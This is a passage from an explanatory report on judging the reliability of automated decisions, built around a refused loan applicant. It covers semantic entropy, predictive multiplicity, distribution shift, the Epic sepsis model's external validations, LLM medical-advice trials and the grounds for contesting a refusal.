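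Paleka and colleagues found some support for using these checks as a substitute for measuring accuracy. They compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), where lower is better. Models that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more severely tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was a poor guide to accuracy. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

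Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put linked questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjusted the answers to fit together. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious inconsistencies between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious inconsistencies between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

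A system that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules for opposite and reworded questions, but its answers are useless. The lender's formula also satisfies them, because it calculates a single probability of repayment and could subtract it from one to get the probability of default. Satisfying these rules therefore doesn't show that our applicant's 0.50 is a good estimate.

### Agreement among samples as a sign of confidence

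Operators also use repeated answers to estimate how confident a model is about a particular case. Because the wording can vary while the answer stays the same, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2024 a measure that compares meanings, called semantic entropy:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
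3. Work out the share of the answers in each group, p(C), and calculate −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

Ten refusals in different words form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Six refusals and four approvals give about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. High values suggest that the model's answer is arbitrary, and the operator can send such cases to a person.

The measure can't detect an error that the model repeats. On a multiple-choice test, every letter is its own meaning, so a model that gives the same wrong letter ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. The general-knowledge tests by Pinhanez and colleagues show how common this is. If an operator had treated every answer with fewer than nine matching runs out of ten as a possible error, it would have flagged roughly these shares at a temperature of 1:

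| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 6% | 1% |

The first model's answers disagreed so often that the flag conveyed little information. The larger models' answers rarely disagreed, so most of their errors went unflagged. Llama 3.3 70B was right on about 80% of all the questions and 83% of those where its ten answers matched, so matching answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers in general. These models date from 2023 and 2024. If newer ones are more consistent, checking for agreement may find an even smaller share of their mistakes.

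### A second model that approves her

So far the cases have varied and the model has stayed the same. The lender could also have chosen another model. Suppose its staff built a second formula that is exactly as accurate as the first on past loans:

log-odds of repayment = 0.2 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × loan − 0.2 × missed payments

Our applicant's log-odds are now 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, so her probability of repayment is 0.62. This is above the threshold of 0.60, so she gets the loan. The second formula gives more weight to income and less to missed payments. Another applicant, who earns 20, wants to borrow 8.5 and has never missed a payment, would get the loan under the first formula, with a probability of 0.61, but not under the second, with 0.59.

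Models of about equal accuracy can give different decisions on the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show which model to believe. When two models disagree about whether a past borrower repaid, one is right and the other wrong, so if they are equally accurate overall, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements.

Equally accurate models can also disagree about many applicants. If two models are each wrong about a share e of applicants, they can disagree on up to 2e of them, when they never make the same mistake. The models that Krishna and colleagues trained on German loan records were wrong about roughly a quarter of the applicants, so two such models could differ on up to about half of all decisions.

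Real models probably share many mistakes and differ less than that, but the differences can still be large. To illustrate explanation methods, Freiesleben and colleagues trained two decision trees on German credit records and tested them on 200 people, of whom 140 were good risks. The simpler tree classified 73% of the 200 correctly and refused 7.1% of the good risks. The more complex tree classified 68% correctly and refused 26.4% of the good risks. These rates imply that the simpler tree refused 10 good risks and approved 44 bad ones, while the complex tree refused 37 and approved 27. Even if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the trees decided differently on at least 44 people, or 22%. The simpler tree was somewhat more accurate, so this isn't a pure case of multiplicity. But someone who saw only the two accuracy figures, five percentage points apart, would be unlikely to guess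 that more than a fifth of the decisions depended on the choice of tree.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun used the term "predictive multiplicity" in a 2020 study. A. Feder Cooper and others later found, in work Priest cites, that retraining a model can change its predictions so much that individual decisions are effectively arbitrary. When they accounted for this variation, much of the apparent benefit of common methods for making models fairer disappeared.

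Changing the language model can have similar effects. The share of decisions that changed in Basu and Chakraborty's swaps ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of résumés whose names suggested different races. The racial gap changed direction between the 2023 and 2024 models, which the paper links to changes in how developers trained them. A lender that updates its model could therefore reverse a preference without intending to.

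### A minimum error rate across models

The reasoning about pairs of wordings also works for models. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, changing only choices that it has no particular reason to prefer, such as the random starting point. Seventy of the resulting models refuse our applicant and 30 approve her. If approval is right, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general:

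P(a model from this process is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

A decision is wrong here if it differs from the one the lender would make knowing the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's recorded details. If that probability is 0.55, which is below the lender's threshold, refusing her is right even if she would have repaid.

The bound depends on several assumptions. Her recorded details must be correct. The model in service must be a random draw from the same process as the others, with no good reason to think it is better. The lender must draw the comparison models at random, without looking at her result. Our second formula doesn't meet these conditions, because it is an invented example that happens to approve her. So one approval and one refusal don't prove that the process is wrong about her half the time.

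With few models, the estimate tends to be too low. If the process approves her half the time, the true minimum is 50%. But two randomly drawn models will agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, so the estimates average 25%. An operator that trains only a few alternatives could easily find no disagreement about someone whose decision depends on luck.

A lender could fairly object that the bound doesn't show which decision is wrong. The proof holds whether approval or refusal is right. If refusal is right, all 70 models that refuse our applicant are correct, including the one in service, and the 30 that would have approved her are wrong. She therefore can't conclude that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The 30% describes how reliably the lender's process produces models that decide her case correctly.

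The lender can't use the same figures to prove its decision right either. All the models learned from the same old loans and may share the same faults, so a 70 to 30 majority isn't equivalent to agreement among independent experts. The split does show that the evidence the lender relied on didn't settle her case. Whether that is a reason to reverse the decision is a separate question.

Agreement among all the models would not show that their decision was right, because they all use the same record of her. If she earned 37 instead of 40, both formulas would refuse her, with probabilities of 0.47 and 0.59, and the estimated minimum error rate would be zero. Once the lender removed a stranger's missed payment from her file, both would approve her, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.63.

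## Stated accuracy and performance under changed conditions

The lender may tell our applicant that its system is right 93% of the time. A model can be repeatable, consistent and well explained whatever its accuracy, so this claim needs its own evidence, usually a test on past cases whose outcomes the lender knows. Before she relies on the figure, she needs to know whose cases were used and whether conditions have changed since then.

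### What an accuracy figure averages over

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. If the cases fall into groups, overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by size:

accuracy = Σ (group's share of the cases) × (accuracy in that group)

Suppose the system is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If 90% of the test cases were salaried, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. In 1,000 such cases, it makes 45 mistakes about the 900 salaried applicants and 25 about the 100 self-employed ones, so the self-employed receive more than a third of the wrong decisions.

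If the lender then advertises to self-employed people until they make up half its applicants, accuracy falls to 85%, although neither the system nor each person's chance of a correct decision has changed. Even before the advertising, a self-employed applicant who relied on the 93% figure had a 25% chance of a wrong decision.

The average also combines easy cases with hard ones. If half of the people with our applicant's score of 0.50 repay, the predictions of default that lead to their refusal are correct only half the time. For people with a score of 0.05, those predictions are correct 95% of the time. She can't tell from the overall figure whether her case is easy or hard.

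A test on past loans also covers only people the lender approved, so it leaves out refused applicants like ours. To measure how often its refusals are wrong, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants who score below its threshold and accept that some of them will not repay.

### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now meets. Let x stand for the recorded inputs and y for the outcome. Three kinds of shift concern the cases themselves, and a fourth concerns the people around the system:

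- Population: the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but people with the same inputs have the same outcomes as before. The lender's new self-employed applicants could be an example.
- Base rate: an outcome becomes more or less common, so P(y) changes, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Fraud might become rarer, for instance, while fraudsters use the same tricks.
- Relation between inputs and outcome: P(y given x) changes. In a recession, people with the same income and loan may repay less often.
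- Use: people enter different information into the system, or respond to its outputs differently, than they did in the test.

Real changes often combine several of these. A recession might change who applies for loans as well as how many of them repay.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome can be hard to notice. Suppose a recession lowers everyone's true log-odds of repayment by 0.4. The formula still gives some applicants a 0.60 probability of repayment and the lender still approves them, but only about half of them now repay. Repeat runs would still give 0.60, and a list of factors would look the same as before the recession.

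A change in the base rate can make a system's warnings much less reliable while barely changing its accuracy. For example, a fraud detector might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of fraudulent applications, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of honest ones. The table shows its results for 10,000 applications.

| | 10% are fraudulent | 1% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
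| Honest applications flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value. If *b* is the base rate, it equals

sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

An honest applicant has a 5% chance of being flagged in either column, but a flag is weaker evidence of fraud when fraud is rare. An investigator who learned the job when fraud was common would expect most flagged people to be guilty, even though about 85% of them are honest once fraud falls to 1%. At that rate, the detector would also be less accurate than a program that flags nobody, which would be right in 99% of cases.

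### A sepsis model in hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals began using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

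Researchers measured how well the Epic model separated patients with and without sepsis by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. By these numbers, only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model classified about 80% of all stays correctly, compared with about 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

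Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for one of its models, based on studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The review's pooled result from outside tests of that model was 0.65. But for another Epic model, which predicts unplanned readmissions, the pooled result was 0.70, close to Epic's own 0.73.

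Moving the sepsis model to a new hospital may explain only part of the gap in accuracy. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected. The measured accuracy of a lender's model likewise depends on whether the lender counts a loan as bad after one late payment or only when it gives up on the debt.

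Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For each health system, they used the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

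| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of its alerts would have been right.

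Hospitals also can't assume that a threshold used elsewhere will work for them. A score of 20 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at the other three health systems. All four had already adjusted the model to their own patients, but they still needed to test it locally.

The table counts each visit once, although the model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. That figure is more useful than the per-visit one to a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score. The table also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Depending on the site, they made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

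As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic. Their patients don't benefit from the better model or the careful outside test.

### Medical advice from language models

The Epic tests measured a model's predictions. Language models often work through a conversation, so their results also depend on what users tell them and what users do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

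Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

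| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used the models were no better at choosing a response than those who didn't, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned model.

Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message gave only partial information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their results with the full scenario. People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those in people's final answers. In an extreme case, two people described a brain haemorrhage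 in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without real people didn't predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The models also did better with simulated users than with real people, and their results varied less.

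All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice. But the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, so more medical knowledge could not have closed much of the gap. A lender would face a similar problem if it tested a language model on complete files and then let applicants describe their finances in a chat. An applicant who forgot to mention part of her income could get a wrong decision from a model with excellent test results.

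### Identity checks under realistic attack

A lender that takes applications online may ask for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. If an impostor passes the check, takes out a loan in somebody else's name and doesn't repay it, the missed payments could appear on the victim's credit file.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested selfie verification and liveness detection systems in 2025 with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems for matching selfies to documents met all of the department's minimum requirements, and five met its stricter goals, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. Three systems rejected genuine users more than half the time.

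The median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates in those cases. A false-match rate based on random pairs of people therefore doesn't measure the relevant risk if fraudsters can choose victims who resemble them. One company, Shufti, reported low rates in both cases, but its rate for similar impostors (50 false matches in 250,000 attempts, or 0.02%) was at least twice its overall rate of less than 0.01%.

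The systems for recognising fake documents did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives results for seven of them. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

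Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, in an earlier round of tests, document checks performed differently depending on the phone and the state that issued the document. In a test of whether systems could recognise a live person, those that required the user to do something had error rates of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The earlier document tests used 1,000 real documents and 1,000 fakes, which is useful for measuring both kinds of error. Hardly any lender receives as many fakes as genuine documents, so a lender would have to recalculate how often a rejection is right for its own mix.

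The department didn't publish detailed results for the earlier document tests, to avoid helping fraudsters. That may be sensible, but it means people wrongly rejected by such a system can't find out how often it makes that mistake.

### Benefit checks after a pilot

The invented fraud detector closely resembles an algorithm used for British housing benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used the algorithm to select claims for review and justified its wide use with data from a pilot. Two of every three high-risk claims reviewed in the pilot were for the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a page by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that over the next three years, two thirds of the flagged claims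 were legitimate.

The odds that a flag was right therefore fell from 2:1 to 1:2, a factor of four. If the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the odds that a claim was incorrect must also have fallen by a factor of four. Our invented detector would show the same drop if fraud fell from 10% to about 2.7% of cases. But the pilot may also have selected claims differently, or the algorithm may have become worse at recognising incorrect ones. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right, but more than 200,000 people were investigated unnecessarily whatever the cause.

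Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, for bias before and during live use. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the system was trained on historical data and used 15 data points to identify applications for further investigation. An employee then checked them. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by three news organisations, the city revised the algorithm when tests found bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

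The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the historical data, or the earlier tests may have been too small to detect every bias. Whatever the cause, the pilot gave Amsterdam a chance to find the problem before it adopted the system permanently, which is better than a successful pilot followed by three years of mostly mistaken flags.

### Reading a robustness test

The specimen report from AI Verify Foundation includes a robustness test of a mock credit model. The software altered the test cases in ways intended to change the model's predictions, and accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report concludes that the model may not be robust and suggests adding noise to the training data and reconsidering the deployment. The data are made up, so the result only illustrates how to read such a test.

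The first accuracy figure matters as much as the drop. If the model's two possible outcomes were equally common, tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, so a model that scored 50% on both sets of cases would look robust in this test but be useless. When the model is only 26% accurate, a lender could get 74% of cases right by reversing every prediction.

The altered cases show that somebody can find changes to the inputs that mislead the model. Because they don't represent any particular change in the lender's business, they don't show how the model would perform if more self-employed people applied, and a model that withstood the alterations could still fail in a recession.

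### What an honest accuracy statement contains

The lender's claim of 93% would be much more useful with a few details:

- What it counts as a correct decision, and how long it waited to see whether people repaid.
- Which version of the system it tested, when, on how many people, and whom it left out.
- How common repayment was, how often the system refused people who would have repaid, and how often it approved people who didn't.
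- Results for groups that differ, with their uncertainty. If the system was right about 75 of 100 self-employed applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 82%.
- How a simple alternative performed, such as approving everybody or using the old formula.
- Whether the test covered the model alone or the whole process, including the loan officer.
- What change in conditions would lead the lender to withdraw the figure and test again.

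Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, although these duties don't apply yet. The developer must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer also has to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.

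Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the accuracy found in testing, the accuracy the operator can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on.

These rules could expose the difference between 95% and 75% in our example. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and a single overall percentage may not be very informative even if correct. The instructions are also written for the operator, so a lender that buys its system will receive them but the applicant usually won't.

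### What monitoring and outside tests add

An accuracy statement describes a past test, and monitoring checks whether the results still hold. Some changes are visible straight away. For example, the lender can count its self-employed applicants each month, multiply each group's share of applicants by its tested accuracy, add the results, and see the expected average accuracy fall from 93% towards 85%.

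It can sometimes estimate a change in the base rate too, without knowing which cases are fraudulent. The share of applications that the fraud detector flags is

flag rate = sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the base rate of fraud is *b* = (flag rate − 0.05) / 0.85. When fraud falls from 10% to 1%, the flag rate falls from 13.5% to 5.85%, and the lender can calculate the new base rate from it. The calculation fails if fraudsters change their methods, because the sensitivity then changes.

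The change in the recession example is harder to detect, because the applications and scores may look the same as before. The lender has to wait for outcomes, and by the time a three-year loan ends, it will have made many more decisions with the same formula. Early missed payments would give it some warning. It could then raise its threshold or retrain the model, though either change may invalidate advice it gave to people it refused.

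AI Verify includes checks on whether live conditions still match those the system was developed for, and whether the system's own operation could undermine the assumptions behind it. The specimen company had not fully implemented either check. Real operators may not do much better. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for medical AI devices approved in the US, which found that only 9% included a study planned in advance to monitor the device after release.

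When an outsider tests a system, its operator or developer has less influence over the choice of cases, outcomes and thresholds. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose examining the process behind a system as well as its results, at several stages of its development and use. Their evaluators interview the system's users, the communities it affects and the people responsible for it, and compare the answers with a list of good practices.

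Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six practitioners. The early results suggest that the method can find problems specific to a system. The researchers don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better decisions. Independent outside evaluators may also lack access to important data if the operator won't open its records.

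### Can validation replace explanation?

Faithful explanations are hard to produce, and people often learn little from them. *Beyond Explainability* therefore argues that regulators should make validation, which tests whether a system's outputs are reliable, central to assurance. Validation focuses on results, so it can work even for models that nobody can explain. *Beyond Explainability* also warns against using validation as an excuse for secrecy, and says developers should still explain their systems where the costs are reasonable and the benefits significant.

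Konrad and colleagues argue that knowledge of a model's inner workings should not be the deciding condition for using it. A hospital relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and liability when it lets a surgeon operate, and doesn't need a theory of her brain. Such knowledge may not be enough anyway. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazard information researchers could detect inside a model and what the model did about it.

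Even a completely accurate list of the factors behind every alert would not have shown a hospital that the sepsis model was missing two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Likewise, only data on borrowers can show whether the lender's penalty for a missed payment is justified.

However, validation can't show whether the lender decided our applicant's case correctly. She could ask for the system's accuracy on people more like her, but a narrower group contains fewer cases. If the lender found ten past applicants with nearly the same income, loan and payment history, and the system was right about seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 35% to 93%. Even a precise figure for that group would apply to her only if the details on her record were really hers.

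An error in one file also hardly affects overall accuracy. If one file in 1,000 contains a stranger's missed payment, correcting all those files could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The lender might reasonably decide that other improvements matter more to its overall results, even though that one entry makes the difference between refusal and approval for our applicant.

The comparison with surgeons supports her too. If a patient complains about an operation, a good hospital doesn't reply with the surgeon's success rate. It looks at the notes to find out what happened. Konrad and colleagues include this kind of challenge in their own proposal. They would allow a system only for a specific use that is independently checkable, monitored, accountable, open to challenge by the people affected, and revocable. A system scores 1 or 0 on each of the six conditions, and its overall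 result is the lowest score:

result = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A lender that met every condition except the one on challenges would average 5/6 but get an overall result of 0, so high accuracy could not make up for giving applicants no way to obtain reasons and appeal. This position is stronger than replacing explanation with validation, because it requires a system to work well in general and also to let people question its decisions about them.

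A lender can validate its model on many borrowers, show an applicant the record it used for her, and run her case again after correcting any mistakes, all without explaining every part of a neural network. If she passes the threshold with the corrected record, the lender has a specific reason to change its decision, whatever the model's average accuracy.

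## What a person can obtain and use to contest a decision

Our applicant would get her loan if the lender removed the stranger's missed payment from her file and ran the formula again. First she has to find out that the entry exists, prove that it is wrong and persuade somebody at the lender to act. She is contesting the decision rather than seeking recourse, because she thinks the lender should have approved her.

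Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, change its mind. They expect most disputes over automated decisions to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that wants borrowers who will repay has a reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will.

### Four levels of error

They distinguish four things that can be wrong with a decision. The strongest grounds for overturning it come first in the table.

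| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't fit the actual outcome | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit what her true details justify | Her true details give a probability above the lender's threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | It refuses somebody slightly different whom it should approve |
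| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | It gives 0.70 instead of 0.80, and approves either way |

"Epistemic" means related to knowledge and evidence. Suppose a lender lends only to people whose probability of repaying is at least 0.60, and 100 applicants with correct files each have a true probability of 0.50. The lender refuses them all, although about 50 would have repaid. Those 50 refusals are normatively wrong, but all 100 are epistemically right because every applicant's probability is below the lender's threshold. Nobody can tell in advance which 50 would have repaid, so an applicant can usually contest a refusal only on epistemic grounds.

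She could also argue that a threshold of 0.60 is too strict, or that the lender should not use a certain fact about her. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds like these, but they focus on what the lender would recognise as mistakes.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Explanations seem useful for contesting a decision because people can check them against common sense. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model based on German credit records refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly matter, and if it does, it should count against the applicant.

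This clash involves two common intuitions: people with nearly identical details should get the same decision, and asking for a larger loan shouldn't improve anyone's chances. If both are correct, the model decided at least one of the two nearly identical applications wrongly. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, so the refusal wasn't necessarily wrong.

A small invented model makes this clearer. Suppose each applicant has one score, *x*, between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as

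2*x* if *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise

The model therefore approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant with a score of 0.20, and a counterfactual explanation tells her that it would have approved a score of 0.26. She rightly objects that the two scores are almost the same. But the correct decision for both is refusal, so the model was right about her and wrong about the other score. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25 for the second score, but their model's estimate there is exactly 0.5, which isn't enough for approval.)

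A surprising LIME list proves even less. For an applicant with a score of 0.6, LIME would correctly report that a higher score lowers the faulty model's estimate, when it should raise it. But the model approves everyone with a score from 0.5 to 0.7, and all of them should be approved except those at exactly 0.5. The applicant has found an error in the model's probabilities, but no wrong decision about anyone with a score close to hers.

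The Anchors method searches for a few conditions that are enough to keep a model's decision the same for almost all similar cases. For example, a simple model of the German credit records refused all 83 training cases with a low value for current account status and a loan of more than 31.5 months. An applicant might think that good savings should outweigh those two conditions. If she is right, and enough similar cases meet both conditions and also have good savings, the model must be wrong about some of them. Again, her own case may not be one of those.

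Common sense can also be mistaken, and when it is, a decision that conflicts with it isn't evidence of a flaw in the model. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old with the same income, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. People with very high incomes may sometimes have irregular earnings and be riskier to lend to.

Most models make mistakes somewhere, so the lender could concede all of this and still stand by its refusal. However, Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. The overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. The triggering standard is lower and requires only enough evidence of a possible error to justify reviewing the case. If asking for a larger loan made approval more likely, that would be a good reason for a review. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Freiesleben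 and colleagues are mostly asking about reversal, while Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard.

### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal: wrong input data, overlooked facts, and disagreement among equally good models.

**Wrong input data** is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. Errors can enter when an applicant fills in a form, when a lender transfers data between systems, or when the lender mistakes a public record about someone with the same name for the applicant's. The applicant normally knows only the details she supplied, so she would need to see all the data the lender used to check it for errors.

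She also needs to know whether the error changed the decision. If the lender had recorded her income as 40 when it was 42, correcting it would raise her probability only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the refusal would stand. Removing the missed payment raises her probability to 0.65, which reverses the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend what-if access, which would let her try a limited number of alternative inputs on the lender's model.

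The proof that such an error makes a decision contestable assumes that the model is right about people whose details are correct. That is a big assumption for most models, but the lender cannot credibly deny it, because calling the 0.65 unreliable would cast doubt on the model it used to refuse her.

A counterfactual is an unreliable way to find such an error. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have been enough, she could work out that hers was already lower and notice the error. But the bank might send a counterfactual about something else. Our applicant would learn nothing about the missed payment from a letter offering her a loan of 10.9. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask people to confirm their records.

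**Overlooked facts** matter when the record is correct but incomplete. A student flagged for cheating by software might be able to show dated drafts of her essay, which a teacher would consider but which were never given to the software. Or suppose that half the people with our applicant's recorded details repay, but 70% of those who have also held the same job for ten years do. Proof that she has held hers that long would put her above the threshold, even if nothing on file was false.

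Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that decisions based on more information are wrong no more often than decisions based on less, provided the models make the best possible use of the information they have. But the proof holds only if the threshold is 0.50. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.60 and it has 200 applicants, of whom 61% would repay. It approves them all, and 78 default. If it had first learned a fact that divided them into 100 people with a 0.59 probability of repaying and 100 with a 0.63 probability, it would have refused the first group, 59 of whom would have repaid, and approved the second, 37 of whom would have defaulted. It would then have made 96 wrong decisions instead of 78.

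The argument also holds for the cost of the lender's mistakes, not only their number. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense for a lender that considers a default 1.5 times as bad as turning away somebody who would have repaid. With that weighting, the extra information lowers the cost of its mistakes from 117 to 114.5, so it still serves the lender's aims, though it may not serve every applicant's.

In practice, the lender has no model that can process every kind of information an applicant might bring. Our applicant has to explain why her ten years in the job should change the model's estimate, and a person has to judge whether she is right. Freiesleben and colleagues think this matters most when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the case. The model gave our applicant a probability of 0.50, which is about as uncertain as its estimates can be.

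**Disagreement among equally good models** can show, within the limits described earlier, that the lender's training process often gets people like her wrong. Ten models might all put her probability between 0.57 and 0.63, close enough to the threshold that some approve her and others don't. Or five might put it near 0.20 and five near 0.90, in which case the lender can learn very little about her from its data. Both cases could produce a 50–50 split, so the lender should report the probabilities as well as the split.

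Disagreement between models doesn't show which of them are right, so it is weaker evidence for reversing a decision than a corrected record. It seems a better reason to have a person review the case and consider facts that none of the models had.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

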